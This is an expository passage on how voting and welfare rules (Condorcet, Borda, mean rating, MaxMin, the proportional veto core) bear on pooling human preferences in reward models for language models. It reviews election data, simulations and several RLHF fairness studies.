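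A few votes can determine whether a real election has a cycle. About 10,000 people voted in the 2021 council election for Ward 2 of Minneapolis. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked Arab higher instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In the other US election without a Condorcet winner, for a school board seat in Oakland in 2022, the smallest of the three margins was 46 votes.

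The Scottish and US collections contain 16 elections without a Condorcet winner. Minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method chose the same winner in all of them except two with ties. The earlier four-response examples, in which these rules chose different winners, may therefore be unusual. However, the winners that Todd and Volić list don't always match the margins they report. All three rules, as defined earlier, would choose Arab in Minneapolis because her only defeat is the narrowest, but the published table lists Worlobah as the winner. This may be because Todd and Volić measured a defeat by the number of votes for the winning side instead of the margin. The two measures can differ when voters leave some candidates unranked.

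### How often the Borda count finds the Condorcet winner

Ranked ballots can also show how often majority rule disagrees with the Borda count, which reward models follow under the idealised conditions described earlier. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, assembled 7,582 "elections", most of which have no voters in the usual sense. In a Formula 1 race, for example, the drivers are the candidates and each lap is a vote that ranks them by lap time. Other datasets come from music charts, sports rankings, and indicators of living standards. For each of 12 datasets, Boehmer and Schaar generated 500 elections, each by sampling 15 candidates and 30 votes.

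A Condorcet winner existed in 86% of these elections, and the Borda count picked it in 88% of those, so about 10% of all the elections contained a Condorcet violation. The other 14% had no Condorcet winner, more than half of them because of ties. In 8% of all the elections, some candidate lost no contest but tied at least one, and in about 6%, every candidate lost to at least one other.

Behind these averages, results varied widely between datasets. When the votes were very similar, as with one country's music chart on different days of the same month, about 96% of elections had a Condorcet winner and every rule found it at least 95% of the time. When the votes were indicators of the quality of life in different cities, only 37% had one. That figure comes from repeatedly sampling a single table of 216 cities and 12 indicators, so it could be peculiar to that table. Still, raters who care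 about different qualities in a response resemble the city indicators more than the daily music charts.

The Borda count did worst on the two Formula 1 datasets, where it found the Condorcet winner 77% of the time and the other rules did much better. This is probably because a pit stop or a bad race can drop a fast driver many places. The Borda count deducts a point for each place lost, while in a majority contest the driver loses only one vote against each rival for that lap or race.

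Rules also agree less about the full ranking than about the winner, which matters for reward models because they score every response. Boehmer and Schaar compared the full rankings produced by six rules, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Only the Borda count, Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule had average correlations above 0.5 with one another. When there was no Condorcet winner, agreement on first place fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for all but one pair of rules.

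None of these rates measures the size of the overruled majorities. With 15 candidates and 30 votes, the Borda count can choose a candidate when anywhere from 16 to 27 voters prefer the Condorcet winner to that candidate. The rankings are public, so researchers could count how often each majority size occurs.

### Simulations with honest ratings

Rankings don't show how far apart each rater places two options, so they can't be used to test the mean-rating rule. Darlington simulated ratings instead. In each of 100,000 trials, he placed 100 voters and 10 candidates at random in a two-dimensional space of opinions, and each voter rated every candidate as 10 minus the distance between them. He then compared rules by how close their winners were to the voters' average position.

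Range voting and minimax picked different winners in about 9% of trials. Range voting picked the more central candidate in 6,835 of these, or roughly three quarters, and minimax did so in 2,433. Most of the disagreements are probably Condorcet violations by range voting, because minimax always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and cycles were rare. In a similar simulation with 75 voters, cycles appeared in about one trial in 38.

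This looks like good evidence for averaging, but the test favours it almost by definition. If voter $i$ is at position $v_i$, the voters' average position is $\bar v$, and a candidate is at $c$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |v_i - c|^2 = |c - \bar v|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |v_i - \bar v|^2$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the most central candidate always has the smallest average squared distance from the voters. If ratings fell with squared distance, range voting would get a perfect score. Darlington's ratings fall with distance itself, which is nearly as favourable to range voting. His voters also know every distance exactly and use the rating scale the same way. He acknowledges that exact knowledge gives range voting an unrealistic advantage, and he rejects the method anyway because a few exaggerated ratings can change its result.

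The result is also limited because Darlington drew the voters from a symmetrical bell-shaped distribution. In an infinitely large population of this kind, a candidate closer to the centre has a higher average rating than any candidate farther away and also beats them by majority. The two rules would always agree, so the disagreements in the simulation come from the unevenness of random samples of 100 voters. The simulation includes nothing like the 100-rater example, in which a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. The 9% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often the rules disagree when raters' values conflict.

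The Borda count did better than majority judgment, the rule based on medians, in 69% of the 32,573 trials where their performance differed. With ten candidates and no exaggeration, replacing averages with medians moved the result away from the centre much more often than replacing averages with majority contests did.

In another simulation, Darlington started from elections with a cycle and moved every voter by a small random amount, typically about 1% of the spread of opinion. Within five moves, about a third of the elections had a Condorcet winner. Like the result in Minneapolis, this suggests that a slightly different sample of raters would often remove a cycle. Other cycles were more stable. When he continued until a Condorcet winner appeared, half of the elections took 14 moves or more, and one took 2,939.

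### Why cycles become almost certain on long lists

These results seem to conflict with a theorem by Liu and colleagues, who proved that the chance of a majority cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. For $n \ge 3$ raters and $m$ responses,

$$\Pr(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 m}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that don't depend on $m$. The number of raters stays fixed while the list gets longer. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists also falls to zero, roughly in proportion to $m^{1 - n/\lceil n/2 \rceil}$, where $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ is half the number of raters, rounded up. With three raters, a list four times as long has about half the chance of containing one.

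The proof assumes that each rater independently draws a ranking from the same Luce model, which gives every response $y$ a positive weight $\lambda_y$. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely. The weights may differ, but the ratio of the largest to the smallest must stay below a fixed limit however many responses there are. The result about Condorcet winners still holds if more than half of the raters follow the model and the rest have arbitrary preferences.

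Even a strong favourite eventually fails to be the Condorcet winner as the number of rivals grows, if its advantage is bounded, because a Condorcet winner can't lose a single contest. Suppose one response has a weight of 10 and all the others have a weight of 1. A rater prefers the favourite to any given rival with probability 10/11, or about 91%. With three raters, the rival still wins a majority 2.3% of the time, so the favourite loses an average of 0.3 contests against 14 rivals and 23 against 1,000.

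Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. Their assumptions support something narrower. Under the Luce model, the chance that a random rater prefers $y$ to $z$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_y}{\lambda_y + \lambda_z} = \sigma(\log \lambda_y - \log \lambda_z)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of $\log \lambda_y$, so one set of rewards describes the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population. If the developer cares about the population and the weights differ, recruiting more raters removes the cycles. With 25 raters, the favourite in the example loses to a given rival about once in 19 million contests, so it would almost certainly beat all 1,000 rivals.

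The theorem still holds for 25 raters, but its bound is only informative for extremely long lists. The proven upper bound on the chance of a Condorcet winner includes a factor of $(2\rho)^{2n}$, where $n$ is the number of raters and $\rho$ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. For 25 raters and a ratio of 10, that factor is about $10^{65}$, so the bound rules out almost nothing for lists of realistic length.

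The theorem also counts cycles anywhere on the list, even among responses near the bottom, where they can coexist with a Condorcet winner. Elections have few candidates and many voters, the opposite of the case the theorem covers. In simulations with three responses, Liu and colleagues found that only about 6% of all possible mixtures of the six rankings produce a cycle.

Real preferences also have more structure than independent draws from nearly equal weights. Cycles can't occur if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that candidates can be placed on a line so that, on each side of their favourite, every voter prefers the candidates closer to it. In Boehmer and Schaar's data, few elections were single-peaked or close to it, but most still had a Condorcet winner.

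Long lists are relevant to language models because a model can write thousands of different responses to one prompt. Many will be near-copies, and a cycle among three versions of the same answer does little harm. But if no response beats all its near-copies, there is no Condorcet winner, and Condorcet consistency doesn't restrict the choice. A more useful requirement for long lists would be that the rule choose from the group of similar responses that beats all the others.

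### Condorcet winners among language models

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examines win rates from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models. The win rates cover four tasks: writing text, generating images, interpreting images, and searching the web. The paper includes only models with published prices because it proposes a cheaper way to find the best one.

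All four datasets had a Condorcet winner, and two also contained cycles below the winner. Among models that interpret images, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat every rival. Below it, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In each dataset, at least one model beat another whose average win rate was at least as high. For example, call three of the eight image-generation models P, Q and R. Q beat P in 51% of comparisons, P beat R in 52%, and R beat Q in 52%. Against all seven rivals, P's average win rate was 53.7% and Q's was 52.9%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for every pair would therefore rank P above Q, despite the 51% majority for Q. It would still rank the Condorcet winner first, because the winner had an average win rate of 66% and beat every rival in at least 60% of comparisons.

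These majorities are so narrow that they could be due to chance. A win rate of 51% is two standard errors from an even split only after about 10,000 comparisons of the same pair. A newly added model could also beat the current Condorcet winner.

The options in these datasets are also whole models, and each model's win rate combines votes on many prompts. A model can win most comparisons overall while losing on every political question. Gharat and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that majority contests can usually identify a best model, but little evidence about whether the responses to a single contested prompt have a Condorcet winner.

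### Data with several raters per prompt

To find violations on individual prompts, researchers need several people to judge the same responses. PRISM, a preference dataset with 1,500 annotators, has only one annotator per prompt, so researchers can't determine a majority preference on any of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a newer dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts.

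The choice of responses matters as much as the number of raters. In a survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues found that people wanted responses reflecting a wide range of values, while 21 language models mostly wrote secular responses that emphasised self-expression. When they sampled four responses independently from a model, on average only 15% of sets included at least one response expressing traditional values. Asking one model to write four responses representing diverse values raised this to 60%. They used the second method to generate most of the first-turn responses in Community Alignment. If the four responses to each prompt were similar, the dataset would hide disagreements about values, and the measured rate of Condorcet violations would be misleadingly low.

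Each annotator chose only the best of four responses. If more than half choose the same one, it is the Condorcet winner among those annotators. But if the choices split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the leader could lose to any of the other three, depending on how people rank the responses they didn't choose.

This format also changes which rule a reward model follows. Suppose $n_y$ people choose response $y$, and the developer turns each choice into three comparisons, one against each rejected response. Then $y$ beats $z$ in $n_y$ comparisons and loses in $n_z$, so its share of wins is

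$$\frac{n_y}{n_y + n_z} = \sigma(\log n_y - \log n_z)$$

The Bradley–Terry model fits these shares exactly with rewards of $\log n_y$. It therefore ranks responses by how many people chose them, which is plurality voting, instead of by Borda score. In the 100-rater example, A would come first with 55 choices to B's 45, although training on every rater's full set of comparisons puts B first. Plurality is no more reliable than Borda in general at selecting the Condorcet winner. In the elections Boehmer and Schaar studied, it selected the Condorcet winner 88% of the time, the same as the Borda count, but only 46% of the time for the city indicators.

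Ten raters are also too few to identify close majorities. If 55% of the population prefers A to B, a random group of ten has a majority for B 26% of the time. With so few raters, many apparent violations would be sampling errors, and many real ones would be missed.

CoVal's public rankings are better suited to comparing the Borda count with majority contests, because each person ranked all four responses. Testing the mean-rating rule requires each person to rate every option. The coffee ratings used by Brodkey and colleagues should allow this test for four coffees. The ratings in *Artificial Hivemind* would allow it for AI responses if researchers can tell which ratings came from the same annotator.

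With such data, researchers could calculate each response's average rating and find which response the majority prefers in every pair for the same prompt. They would record whether a Condorcet winner exists, whether it has the highest average, and, if not, what share of raters prefers it to the response that does. The size of the rating gaps on each side would show whether the violation came from a minority with strong preferences or a nearly indifferent majority. Researchers could separate real violations from sampling errors by randomly splitting the raters in half and checking whether the same response beats the average-rating winner in both halves.

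## How each rule treats minorities

A pooling rule can protect a minority in two ways. It can give weight to strong feelings, so that a small group with a lot at stake outweighs a larger group with little, or it can guarantee something to every group of a given size, however strongly everyone else feels. The mean-rating rule gives weight to strong feelings but guarantees a minority nothing. Majority contests do neither, so a group of 45% can lose every time.

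In the 100-rater example, weight for strong feelings is enough. The mean-rating rule picks B, which spares the 45 raters who give A a 1 and costs the other 55 one point each. Majority rule picks A. In this second case, strong feelings don't help the minority:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 70 raters | 10 | 5 |
| 30 raters | 0 | 5 |
| Average rating | 7 | 5 |

Each rater scores one option five points above the other, so the average favors the larger group's choice, as a majority vote does. Both rules pick X, even though 30 raters put it at the bottom of the scale and everyone rates Y at the midpoint. The objection to X is about how value is distributed, so someone who cares only about total value will see nothing wrong with the result.

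Giving weight to strong feelings can also let a small group impose its favourite when nobody needs protecting. Suppose all 100 raters give response P a 6, while 78 give response Q a 5 and the other 22 give it a 10. Q wins with an average of 6.1 to P's 6, so the 22 overrule the 78 who prefer P, even though P would have suited the 22 reasonably well. In an average, a one-point gain counts the same whether it makes a good response better or spares someone an awful one.

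The Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses, as Halpern and colleagues note, but whether it protects the 30 raters here by picking Y depends on what else the language model wrote. With only X and Y, it follows the majority and picks X. If there are also two weak responses, V and W, which all 100 raters rate 2 and 1, X gets 70 × 3 = 210 points and Y gets 70 × 2 + 30 × 3 = 230, so Y wins. With V but not W, X wins by 140 to 130. If the two extra responses were instead versions of X that everyone ranks just below it, X would win by 270 to 90.

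### From the average to the minimum

Welfare economists have a family of formulas that runs from the average, which ignores inequality, to the minimum, which considers only the worst-off person. If rater $i$ values response $y$ at $u_i(y) \ge 0$, the *power mean* is

$$W_\alpha(y) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(y)^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means a stronger aversion to inequality. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the average. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks responses by Nash welfare, the product of the raters' values. As $\alpha$ grows without limit it approaches the lowest value that any rater gives. Applied to both cases, it gives:

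| $\alpha$ | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 4.30 | 7.35 | 7.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3.63 | 7.27 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 2.92 | 7.20 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 7.06 | 0 | 5 |
| ∞ (minimum) | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

B beats A at every setting in the table. In the 70–30 case, the winner changes from X to Y at $\alpha \approx 0.49$, so a moderate aversion to inequality is enough to protect the 30 raters. The same aversion prevents the 22 enthusiasts from deciding the winner, because P overtakes Q once $\alpha$ is above about a third.

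*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) was an early application of these formulas to language models. Small groups of people in the UK wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind then drafted 16 statements meant to win the group's agreement. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, given what that person had written. A power mean combined each draft's predictions, and the group received the draft with the highest result.

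People preferred the resulting statements to the best human-written opinion more than 65% of the time. But when Bakker and colleagues compared welfare functions, they found no reliable difference in the average or lowest agreement rating. This is probably because every draft came from a model trained to write well-received group statements, so the draft with the highest average usually had one of the highest minimums too. The choice of welfare function matters when the options include something like X, and there may have been few such options among these drafts. Some of the same researchers later built the Habermas Machine, which uses the Schulze method instead.

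### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the minimum to groups of raters instead of individuals. Their method fits a separate reward model $r_g$ to each group $g$ and trains the language model on

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}[r_g(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

In each round, the training program finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score, then adjusts the policy to raise that score.

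The developer needs to know how many groups there are, but not which raters belong to each. The program starts with one reward model per group and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's comparisons. It then refits each model to the comparisons from its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

*MPO* (2025) connects this objective to training on a weighted sum of rewards. The minimum of several numbers equals their weighted average when all the weight is on the smallest, so MaxMin training amounts to weighted training in which the weights keep moving towards whichever group is doing worst. In the 100-rater example, without the KL penalty, the best policy produces A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, which gives both groups an average of 6.33. Under B alone, the larger group would get 6 and the smaller group 9, so protecting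 the worst-off group can favour the majority.

To show why a single reward model fails minorities, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with opposing tastes, varied the size of the groups, and measured how often one reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Ratio of group sizes | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
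| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurs by the time the majority outnumbers the minority 2:1. At that ratio, the minority is a third of the raters, and the reward model's predictions for them are already no better than chance. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from controlled data with fixed groups, and argues that later interventions treat only the symptoms of a problem that begins with the training objective.

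MaxMin training did better for the smaller group than a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mix of the two groups' data. On one pair of tastes, MaxMin's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time by the larger group's standards and 60.0% by the smaller group's. The single reward model's figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. On two other pairs, MaxMin's advantage for the smaller group was 10 points or more. However, Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the MaxMin reward models on groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on an equal mix. That model scored 56.0% and 52.0% on the first pair, and on the other two, MaxMin's advantage for the second group was only two or three points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points.

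The equal split also made the groups easier to find. The program sorted all the simulated raters correctly by the fourth round, but they came from two known groups of 30 with sharply different instructions. A real minority may be small, hard to distinguish from other groups, or one of several minorities.

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how far single-reward training leaves a group from its own ideal policy. The bound grows as the group's share of the data shrinks and its tastes diverge from everyone else's. They call this an impossibility result, but part of the gap comes from using one policy for everyone. If two groups want opposite things, any one policy, including a MaxMin policy, will disappoint at least one of them.

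### When the minority is very small

A separate reward model for each group helps only if each group supplies enough data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated an experiment on film reviews in which most raters want positive text and a minority wants short text. Under MaxMin training, the minority approached parity with the majority only when it made up about 20% of the raters.

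Their own method gives all groups a common set of learned features and fits only the weights on those features separately. If everyone values correct answers, for instance, the majority's comparisons help the minority's reward model recognise correctness. They tested it on school mathematics problems, where the simulated majority wanted brief correct answers and the minority wanted correct answers with elaborate step-by-step reasoning. These are the minority's average scores (a policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.415):

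| Minority share | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helps when the minority is 10% or less and hurts slightly when it is larger, though on film reviews it helped at every minority size tested, from 1% to 20%. MaxMin scores much lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority. More data shouldn't lower the score, so results probably vary a lot between training runs.

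Mukherjee and colleagues also give an error bound for each group that depends on the size of the whole dataset, not the size of the group. This bound is too optimistic, because each group's weights still have to be estimated from its own comparisons, and a group that contributed none could have any weights.

### Objections to protecting the worst-off

The minimum rule can let one unhappy group decide the outcome. Suppose 95 raters give one response a 10 and another a 3, while five raters give them 1 and 2. The minimum rule picks the second response, so the 95 lose seven points each (665 in total) and the five gain one point each (five in total). A group can also make its favourite win by giving every other response a 0.

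A developer can address this by choosing a smaller $\alpha$. Nash welfare picks the first response in this case (by a geometric mean of 8.9 to 2.9) and still picks Y in the 70–30 case. But it still lets one rater rule out any response by giving it a 0, which makes the product 0.

Using groups instead of individuals also limits the power of one extreme rater, but the result then depends on how the developer divides the raters. In the 70–30 case, MaxMin protects the 30 raters if they form their own group. If all 100 raters form one group, the minimum over groups is the average, and X wins. If the 30 share a group with 30 of the others, that group's average is 5 for both responses, and X and Y tie.

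The hardest objection to the Nash rule is that its winner depends on where the rating scale puts zero. In the 70–30 case, adding three points to every rating changes nobody's preferences, but it changes the Nash winner from Y to X, because the geometric mean is then 8.4 for X and 8 for Y. *Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023), a study of rules for dividing a budget, leaves out Nash welfare for a related reason. It measures how far each outcome falls short of each person's ideal, and the product of people's values has no natural equivalent for losses.

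Averaging scores requires a point to mean the same amount for every rater, but the raters' scales can have different zeros. Nash welfare multiplies the scores, so it requires a meaningful zero for each rater. It doesn't require comparable points, because doubling one rater's scores doubles every option's product and leaves the ranking unchanged. Using the minimum score requires both comparable points and a common zero.

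This is a serious problem for MaxMin-RLHF, because comparisons determine a group's rewards only up to an added constant. In the 100-rater example, the MaxMin policy would never produce A if the larger group rated everything three points higher, and would produce A two thirds of the time if that group rated A and B three points lower. The group's comparisons of A and B would be the same in both cases as in the original example. Mukherjee and colleagues claim that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy is most spread out over responses, which would avoid the problem. But if one group's rewards for two responses are 0 and 1 and another's are 10 and 10, the second group's ideal policy is more spread out even though the first group is worse off.

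One reply is to compare what each group gets with what it could have had, instead of with what other groups get. Brodkey and colleagues train a policy so that, within every listed group, no fixed mix of responses would beat it by more than a small margin in head-to-head comparisons. This needs no zero point, and the groups can overlap. The margin shrinks as a group supplies more comparisons, and listing more groups increases it only slowly. But the method requires knowing each user's groups and can give different users different answers. It could give X to the 70 and Y to the 30, which doesn't help when everyone must get the same response.

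### The proportional veto core

Hervé Moulin proposed a guarantee in 1981 that needs no ratings, no zero points and no list of groups. It lets any group of raters block a share of the responses roughly equal to its share of the raters. With $n$ raters and $m$ responses, a group $T$ blocks a response if everyone in $T$ prefers every response in some set $S$ to it, and

$$\frac{|S|}{m} > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

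The *proportional veto core* is the set of responses that no group of voters can block. For example, a group of 30% of the voters can block any response that all its members rank below more than 70% of the list. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) describes each voter's veto power as marginally less than $m/n$ responses, where $m$ is the number of responses and $n$ is the number of voters. Moulin proved that the core is never empty, as *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) recounts.

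In the 70–30 case with V and W on the list, the 30 raters rank three of the four responses above X. Since 3/4 is more than 0.7, they block X. The 70 raters can't block Y, because they prefer only one response to it and 1/4 is less than 0.3. Everyone prefers Y to V and W, so Y is the only response in the core. But X is the Condorcet winner, so a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner can't always choose from the core. The mean-rating rule also chooses outside the core here, since X still has the highest average.

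Like the Borda count, the guarantee depends on which options are on the list. With only X and Y, the 30 raters can't block anything, and the core contains only X. In the 100-rater example, the core is B when C is on the list and A when it isn't.

The core also ignores strength of preference, so it can select a response with a much lower average rating. Suppose the 70 raters give Y a 0 instead of a 5, so that they rank the responses X, V, W, Y. The 30 raters still block X, the 70 block Y, and everyone prefers V to W. That leaves V, which all 100 raters give a 2, while X averages 7. The Borda count would pick X by 210 points to V's 200. Whether V is a fair compromise or a waste depends on how bad X is for the 30, and the core is computed without that information.

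Some rules lie between majority power and minority protection. In *k-Approval Veto* (2025), each response starts with one point for every rater who ranks it among their top $k$. Raters then take turns, $k$ each, removing a point from their least favourite response that still has points, and the last response with points wins. In the original 70–30 case with V and W, X wins when $k$ is 1 or 2 and Y wins when it is 3 or 4. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) also uses $k$ to control this trade-off, with the proportional veto core at $k = m$.

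### Veto rights over generated text

A language model can write any number of responses, so a share of the list has no fixed meaning. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) replace that share with the probability that a chosen source of text, such as a language model, produces a response in $S$. They also require this probability to exceed $1 - |T|/n$ by $\epsilon$. A response's *critical* $\epsilon$ is the smallest $\epsilon$ at which no group can block it, and a lower value means better protection.

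Chooi and colleagues explain the change with a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze method picks the insult. Under the veto core, any group of more than 1% of raters can block it by preferring the neutral statements. But this protection depends entirely on the model that writes the statements. If it wrote insults 99 times out of 100, blocking one would take more than 99% of raters. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to find the model broadly acceptable.

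A simple procedure finds a response in the core of a sample. The developer collects $m$ responses and asks $m-1$ randomly chosen raters, one after another, to delete the response they like least among those left. Suppose a group $T$ of these raters prefers every response in $S$ to the survivor. Each rater in $T$ deleted a response they liked less than the survivor, so none of them deleted a response in $S$. The other raters must have deleted all of $S$, so $S$ contains at most $m - |T| - 1$ responses, which is too few to block the survivor.

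Chooi and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, the survivor is also close to the core for the whole population. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$ and doesn't depend on population size. Their formula gives about 10,800 responses to guarantee $\epsilon = 0.1$ with 95% confidence. That is far more than a person could read, but much smaller samples worked well in their experiments.

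### How often common rules respect the veto core

For each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play 100 people with detailed invented backgrounds. It wrote a statement for each person and ranked all 100 statements from that person's point of view. Each voting rule saw only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, and the researchers then calculated the winner's critical $\epsilon$ for the full set. The table gives the share of winners with a critical $\epsilon$ below 0.01, with the six topics weighted equally in the last column:

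| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Six-topic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 95% | 100% | 97% |
| Borda | 88% | 85% | 90% |
| Schulze | 75% | 78% | 81% |
| Random statement | 58% | 71% | 70% |
| Instant runoff | 65% | 43% | 66% |
| Plurality | 45% | 23% | 51% |

Veto by consumption always picks from the core of the sample it is given, so its success mainly shows that 20 people and 20 statements were a large enough sample. The ranking of the other rules is more informative. Borda respected minorities' vetoes more often than Schulze, a Condorcet-consistent rule, and plurality did worse than choosing at random. Borda also came first and plurality last among the standard rules on real rankings, including those from Polish local elections, Eurovision and the Habermas Machine's data.

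The differences are smaller than they look, because 70% of random statements also pass. Most statements in these experiments gave no group much reason for a veto. A minority should care more about the worst outcomes. On abortion, the 99th percentile of critical $\epsilon$ was 0.143 for both Borda and Schulze, compared with 0.016 for veto by consumption, so Borda's advantage over Schulze on that topic disappears in the worst cases. Those figures come from about 40 trials, with one language model supplying every opinion, so they can't show how often real raters would lose a veto.

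Chooi and colleagues also asked a language model to write its own common-ground statement. With a mixed population, its statements had low critical $\epsilon$. With only conservative personas, the critical $\epsilon$ of its statement on abortion averaged 0.278 without information about the voters and 0.107 with descriptions of 20 of them. The average was 0.175 for a randomly chosen statement and 0.001 for veto by consumption. A model's statement can therefore be far from common ground for the people it is written for, and giving the model descriptions of those people only partly corrects this.

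## Pooling rules for pluralistic reward models

The Condorcet criterion assumes that everyone gets the same response, but a developer who wants to serve people with conflicting values can sometimes give them different ones. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "pluralistic". Under *Overton pluralism*, named after the Overton window, the range of publicly acceptable opinions, the system covers all the reasonable answers, often within one response meant for everyone. Under *distributional pluralism*, it gives each answer as often as the people in some population would. Under *steerable pluralism*, it adapts its answer to a particular perspective, such as the user's.

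In the 100-rater example, distributional pluralism means answering 55% of requests with A and 45% with B. Steerable pluralism means giving A to the 55 raters who like it best and B to the other 45. The Condorcet criterion rules out the 55–45 split because it requires A every time, and even a maximal lottery always gives A here. The criterion doesn't apply to a system that can give different people different answers. A developer could get the split with *random dictatorship*, which picks a rater at random for each request and uses that rater's favourite.

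Compared with always giving A, random dictatorship lowers the larger group's average rating from 7 to 6.55 and raises the smaller group's from 1 to 4.6. Always giving B would raise the smaller group's average to 9 and lower the larger group's only slightly further, to 6. Random dictatorship selects each option in proportion to how many people rank it first, and it doesn't favor compromises.

### One answer for everyone

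The Condorcet criterion applies when one response has to serve everyone, but a response can win every majority contest without being widely acceptable. If raters accept any response they rate 5 or higher, all 100 accept B and only 55 accept A. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal this, because a rater who prefers A to B might accept both or neither.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people in Malaysia directly whether AI-written responses were acceptable. The prompts came from local online discussions on subjects such as religion, language and work, and each had three responses. Participants marked each response as acceptable or not, and could accept any number of the three, including none. The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three participants judging each prompt.

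On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three participants. A system that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others, which Chua and colleagues argue often reflect a legitimate local point of view. For example, "1957" and "1963" are both defensible answers to a question about Malaysia's independence, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

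Two or more responses had majority support on 79% of prompts, but this is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The stricter count is also close to chance, since all three participants accepted the same two or more responses on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected at random. These results show that participants accepted most of the responses they read, but not that groups agreed on particular sets of responses.

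A more robust result is that participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgments, which a forced-choice format would have hidden. Chua and colleagues present the study as a diagnostic exercise and don't claim to estimate opinion in Malaysia. With three judges per prompt, a response that only half the population accepts has a 50% chance of getting a two-thirds majority.

A developer can also train a language model to write responses that cover several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a single small model, whereas an earlier system needed an extra model to summarise the outputs of several community-specific models. In the 100-rater example, such a response would be a fourth option that makes the case for both A and B. Whether it would win a majority contest depends on the raters. Sorensen and colleagues point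 out that people tend to prefer assertive answers, so a reward model trained on comparisons could score a balanced response below a one-sided one.

### Answers in proportion to views

Ordinary RLHF can produce proportional answers, but only by coincidence. If A and B are the only responses and start out equally likely, a model trained with $\beta = 1$ gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, because the fitted rewards differ by exactly $\log(55/45)$. If C is added as a third response, the same training produces a model that gives A 33% of the time, B 55% and C 12%. A larger $\beta$ moves the model towards always giving the response with the highest reward.

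Sorensen and colleagues found signs of this narrowing in real models. They compared language models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with people's survey answers, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from US answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after the model was trained to follow instructions and human preferences. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. For comparison, the distance between US and Japanese answers was 0.26. These models are now old, and the before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model from the rest of the training.

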